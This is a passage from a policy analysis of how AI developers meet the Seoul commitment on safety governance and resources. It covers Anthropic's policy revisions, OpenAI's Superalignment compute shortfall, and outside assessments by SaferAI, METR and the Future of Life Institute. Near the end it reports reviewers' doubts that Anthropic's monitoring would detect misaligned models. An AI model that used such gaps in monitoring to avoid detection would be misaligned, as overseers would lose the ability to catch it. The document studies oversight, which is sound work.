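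OpenAI's history shows why these protections matter. Days before the Seoul summit, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Microsoft's general channels offer staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's October 2024 review contains the most detailed public admission of breaches. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced a test named in its policy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

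Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this list, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of it. Its response to the lapses was less reassuring. It began tracking the gaps for the missing techniques, but for the other three lapses it mainly changed or clarified the rule, including by extending the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six. The old rules may well have been bad, but a company that writes its own rules can always resolve a breach by changing them.

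### Learning or loosening

Under commitment VI, signatories must continuously review their governance frameworks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect in May 2025 and version 3.4 in July 2026, and the last five versions came out within five months.

Some of these revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over external reviews and required Anthropic to brief it regularly. This is the kind of review the Seoul text describes, because it changed who checks whom. Other revisions required less of the company. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Anthropic's next security standard had to withstand, eight days before the company first applied that standard to a model.

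Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In the most disputed change, Anthropic dropped that language in Version 3.0 in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful competitors carried on.

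Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, first viewed the change rather negatively but became more positive. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not keep. The promise was already conditional. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy drops the commitment but gives the public Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic is going ahead.

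Williams and Freund also describe the drawbacks of the change. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a company that reports high risk while justifying deployment will attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change supports both sides. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had mitigated the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have learned that the threshold was too vague to use, but removing it also freed the company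 from an obligation that was about to matter.

On balance, the revisions are good evidence that review is continuous, but not that it strengthens the pledge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy that constrains them. The board must approve them, but the trust only has to be consulted. If the trust could veto changes that weaken a safeguard, it would be easier to believe that future revisions reflect learning.

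### Are the resources sufficient?

To judge whether a safety team has enough resources, an outsider would need to know how many people work on evaluations and safeguards, how much computing power they requested and received, and which tests they cut short or skipped before a launch. No signatory publishes enough of this information for an outsider to judge. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies for its index, but participation is voluntary and the companies report on themselves.

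Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", a phrase that closely follows the Seoul wording and is no more exact. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could, at relatively low cost, commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could then at least check whether it had met the minimum.

For now, the best evidence on resources is indirect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its published safety goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outside researchers in its bug bounty programme. That project evidently had enough resources, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged its own success. The lapses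 of 2024 suggest a shortage. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and it chose to test less often, although it could have hired more testers instead.

Money is unlikely to be the main constraint at Anthropic today. Mowshowitz calculates from its October filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. Computing power is scarcer. He estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of it and expects the company to need more, so safety teams must compete for computing power with training runs and paying customers.

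In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 21 May 2024, the day governments announced the Seoul Commitments, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. Both of the team's leaders had left the previous week, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

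The promise came before commitment VI and concerned long-term research, so OpenAI did not break the Seoul pledge by failing to keep the promise. Outsiders could not check the promise, even though it was far more precise than the pledge's "sufficient resources". OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, how much the team received, or whether the 20% was due evenly over the four years. The public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

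## What outside assessments have found

The Seoul text makes no government responsible for judging compliance, and nonprofits have done most of the public checking. The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, was running a tracker, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an early assessment.

### Which companies have published a framework

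Twelve of the twenty signatories have passed the simplest test by publishing a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and NVIDIA, which joined later, have also published one.

The other eight are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Two of them have published more limited documents. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not say how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

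This count dates from December 2025, and at least two of the eight were still missing half a year later. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, was urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one. If its models are advanced enough for the EU Code's safety chapter to apply, a confidential framework could satisfy the regulator and still break the promise made in Seoul.

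Outsiders have almost nothing to assess when a company has no framework. The two largest assessments, by the nonprofit SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, together cover fourteen of the twenty signatories. Neither covers 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute.

### How much the frameworks promise

All twelve frameworks contain something on accountability, according to METR's comparison of their common elements. Most of the other elements appear in fewer frameworks. For example, nine set capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

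METR recorded whether each element was present, and for accountability it looked for "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. A company can meet that test without promising much, as Cohere does. METR found no conditions in Cohere's framework for halting deployment or development, so Cohere's Chief Scientist is accountable for carrying out a framework that omits the central promise of commitment IV.

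SaferAI, based in France, examined how firm and specific the promises were. Its researchers scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% for a practice it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary one, and a promise that it "may" do something scored lower than a promise that it "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the results.

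SaferAI gave companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, with scores ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. It had been just as critical in an earlier round. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's conclusion that AI companies, including Anthropic, were far from having strong risk management.

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for that. They did much worse on the people who might object:

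- **Risk officers.** Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic did well, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and SaferAI could not tell whether that officer is supposed to make decisions or to challenge them.
- **Risk committees.** G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. The median score was zero.
- **Internal audit.** Seven companies scored zero, among them OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft did best with 50%. Its auditors might check only whether staff follow procedure, and not whether the controls work.
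- **Board oversight.** OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, because its framework does not give a board committee responsibility for risk.

Anthropic's first place therefore conceals a weakness in exactly the check that would matter if its chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, which is 55 percentage points above the median and the widest gap in the study. It would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, plausibly because nobody yet has good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI, whereas banks and other industries already use risk committees and internal auditors. If so, the novelty of the technology does not explain companies' weak governance.

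The 75% may be somewhat flattering because it combines promises from companies in very different positions. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. A company can more easily promise a yearly external audit when its models are far from a threshold. G42, which made that promise, came second on governance with 38%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. Anyone can verify that the framework names a committee, but G42's score warrants more caution than the others.

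Some of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed a framework that Meta has since replaced. The Anthropic policy it assessed is five versions older than the latest one in METR's *Published company policies*.

### What the Future of Life Institute graded

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies, all of them signatories except Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company from A to F in six domains. Each expert chose their own weights for the 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

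In the Governance and Accountability domain, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies, xAI, Z.ai, Mistral and DeepSeek, failed.

These grades mostly measure something other than how well companies have met commitment VI. One of the domain's four indicators covers the company's structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The panel judged risk governance in a different domain, Safety Frameworks, as one of four indicators. It counted a company's record on the Seoul Commitments in a third domain, on information sharing.

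Five signatories appear in all three assessments.

| Company | METR: accountability in framework | SaferAI: risk governance | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Present | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Present | 35% | C+ | C |
| xAI | Present | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | Present | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Present | 12% | C | C- |

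The panel's recommendations are more useful than its grades for judging commitment VI, because several concern who makes decisions. The panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

The panel's harshest finding concerned xAI, where it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy. If that is accurate, xAI is breaking commitment VI in two ways, by not providing sufficient resources and by not assigning the most important role. But xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel relied on public material. xAI's silence is some evidence against it, though not proof, because a company with a safety team could easily have corrected the impression.

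### Why the verdicts differ

The assessors disagree partly because they measured different things. METR recorded whether a promise was present, and SaferAI measured how strong it was. The Future of Life Institute also tried to judge what companies do in practice, where there was a public record.

SaferAI gave xAI 75% on whistleblowing because the company's framework promises to protect staff who report breaches, including to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in a domain where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. These results are compatible because SaferAI scored a written promise, while the institute's panel also considered whether xAI had published a full policy and how it had behaved.

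The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a skipped evaluation would probably pay more attention to how Meta has treated dissent than to the wording of the policy.

Google DeepMind's ranking varies most between assessments. It scored lower than Meta and xAI on SaferAI's governance criteria, but the Future of Life Institute ranked it third in both relevant domains. SaferAI assessed only the framework, from which Google had recently removed the names of its safety councils. The Institute's panel could also consider Google's survey answers and other publications. Google has clearly promised little in writing, but neither assessment establishes how much it does in practice.

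Both assessments rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second among these five companies, but agreement between the assessments is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Assessors who read the same documents under the same headings will tend to notice and miss the same things.

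The SaferAI and Future of Life Institute assessments both depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. SaferAI assessed only the companies' frameworks, partly so that large companies would not benefit from publishing more. It acknowledged that this could underrate undocumented governance and overrate empty promises. It also could not judge the quality of the measures, so a company can score well for promising an external audit even if it then hires an auditor who does not understand the models. Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

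Outsiders sometimes catch a lapse. SaferAI noted that xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, although the company had promised to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the document was missing, but not whether xAI had skipped an internal review.

### Reviews with access to Anthropic

METR has come closer to observing practice because Anthropic has shown it non-public material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. This suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to revise its published reasoning, which is useful but much less significant than changing a release decision.

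A second review, from October, was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

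If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, its safety record is weak evidence that its governance works, because a company with poor governance could have had the same record. More capable models will test that governance, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic would notice when its models became capable enough to do great harm.

 

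Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their work as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic chose not to redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a score of zero on whether they commit not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

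Anthropic has since offered more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

The first results came three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR, which had good access, was less sure than Anthropic that those models were still below the company's early warning threshold, and found it plausible that they had already crossed it. The disagreement matters because a threshold only constrains a company if somebody recognises that a model has crossed it.

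METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the redactions were also heavier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the evidence, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's because METR gains nothing from a launch.

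Other companies may have to accept similar scrutiny. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR's reviews of Anthropic have so far covered the risks of misalignment and of AI that automates research. They have not examined whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused an approval, or whether safety staff get the computing power they ask for. A team with employee-like access could probably find out both.
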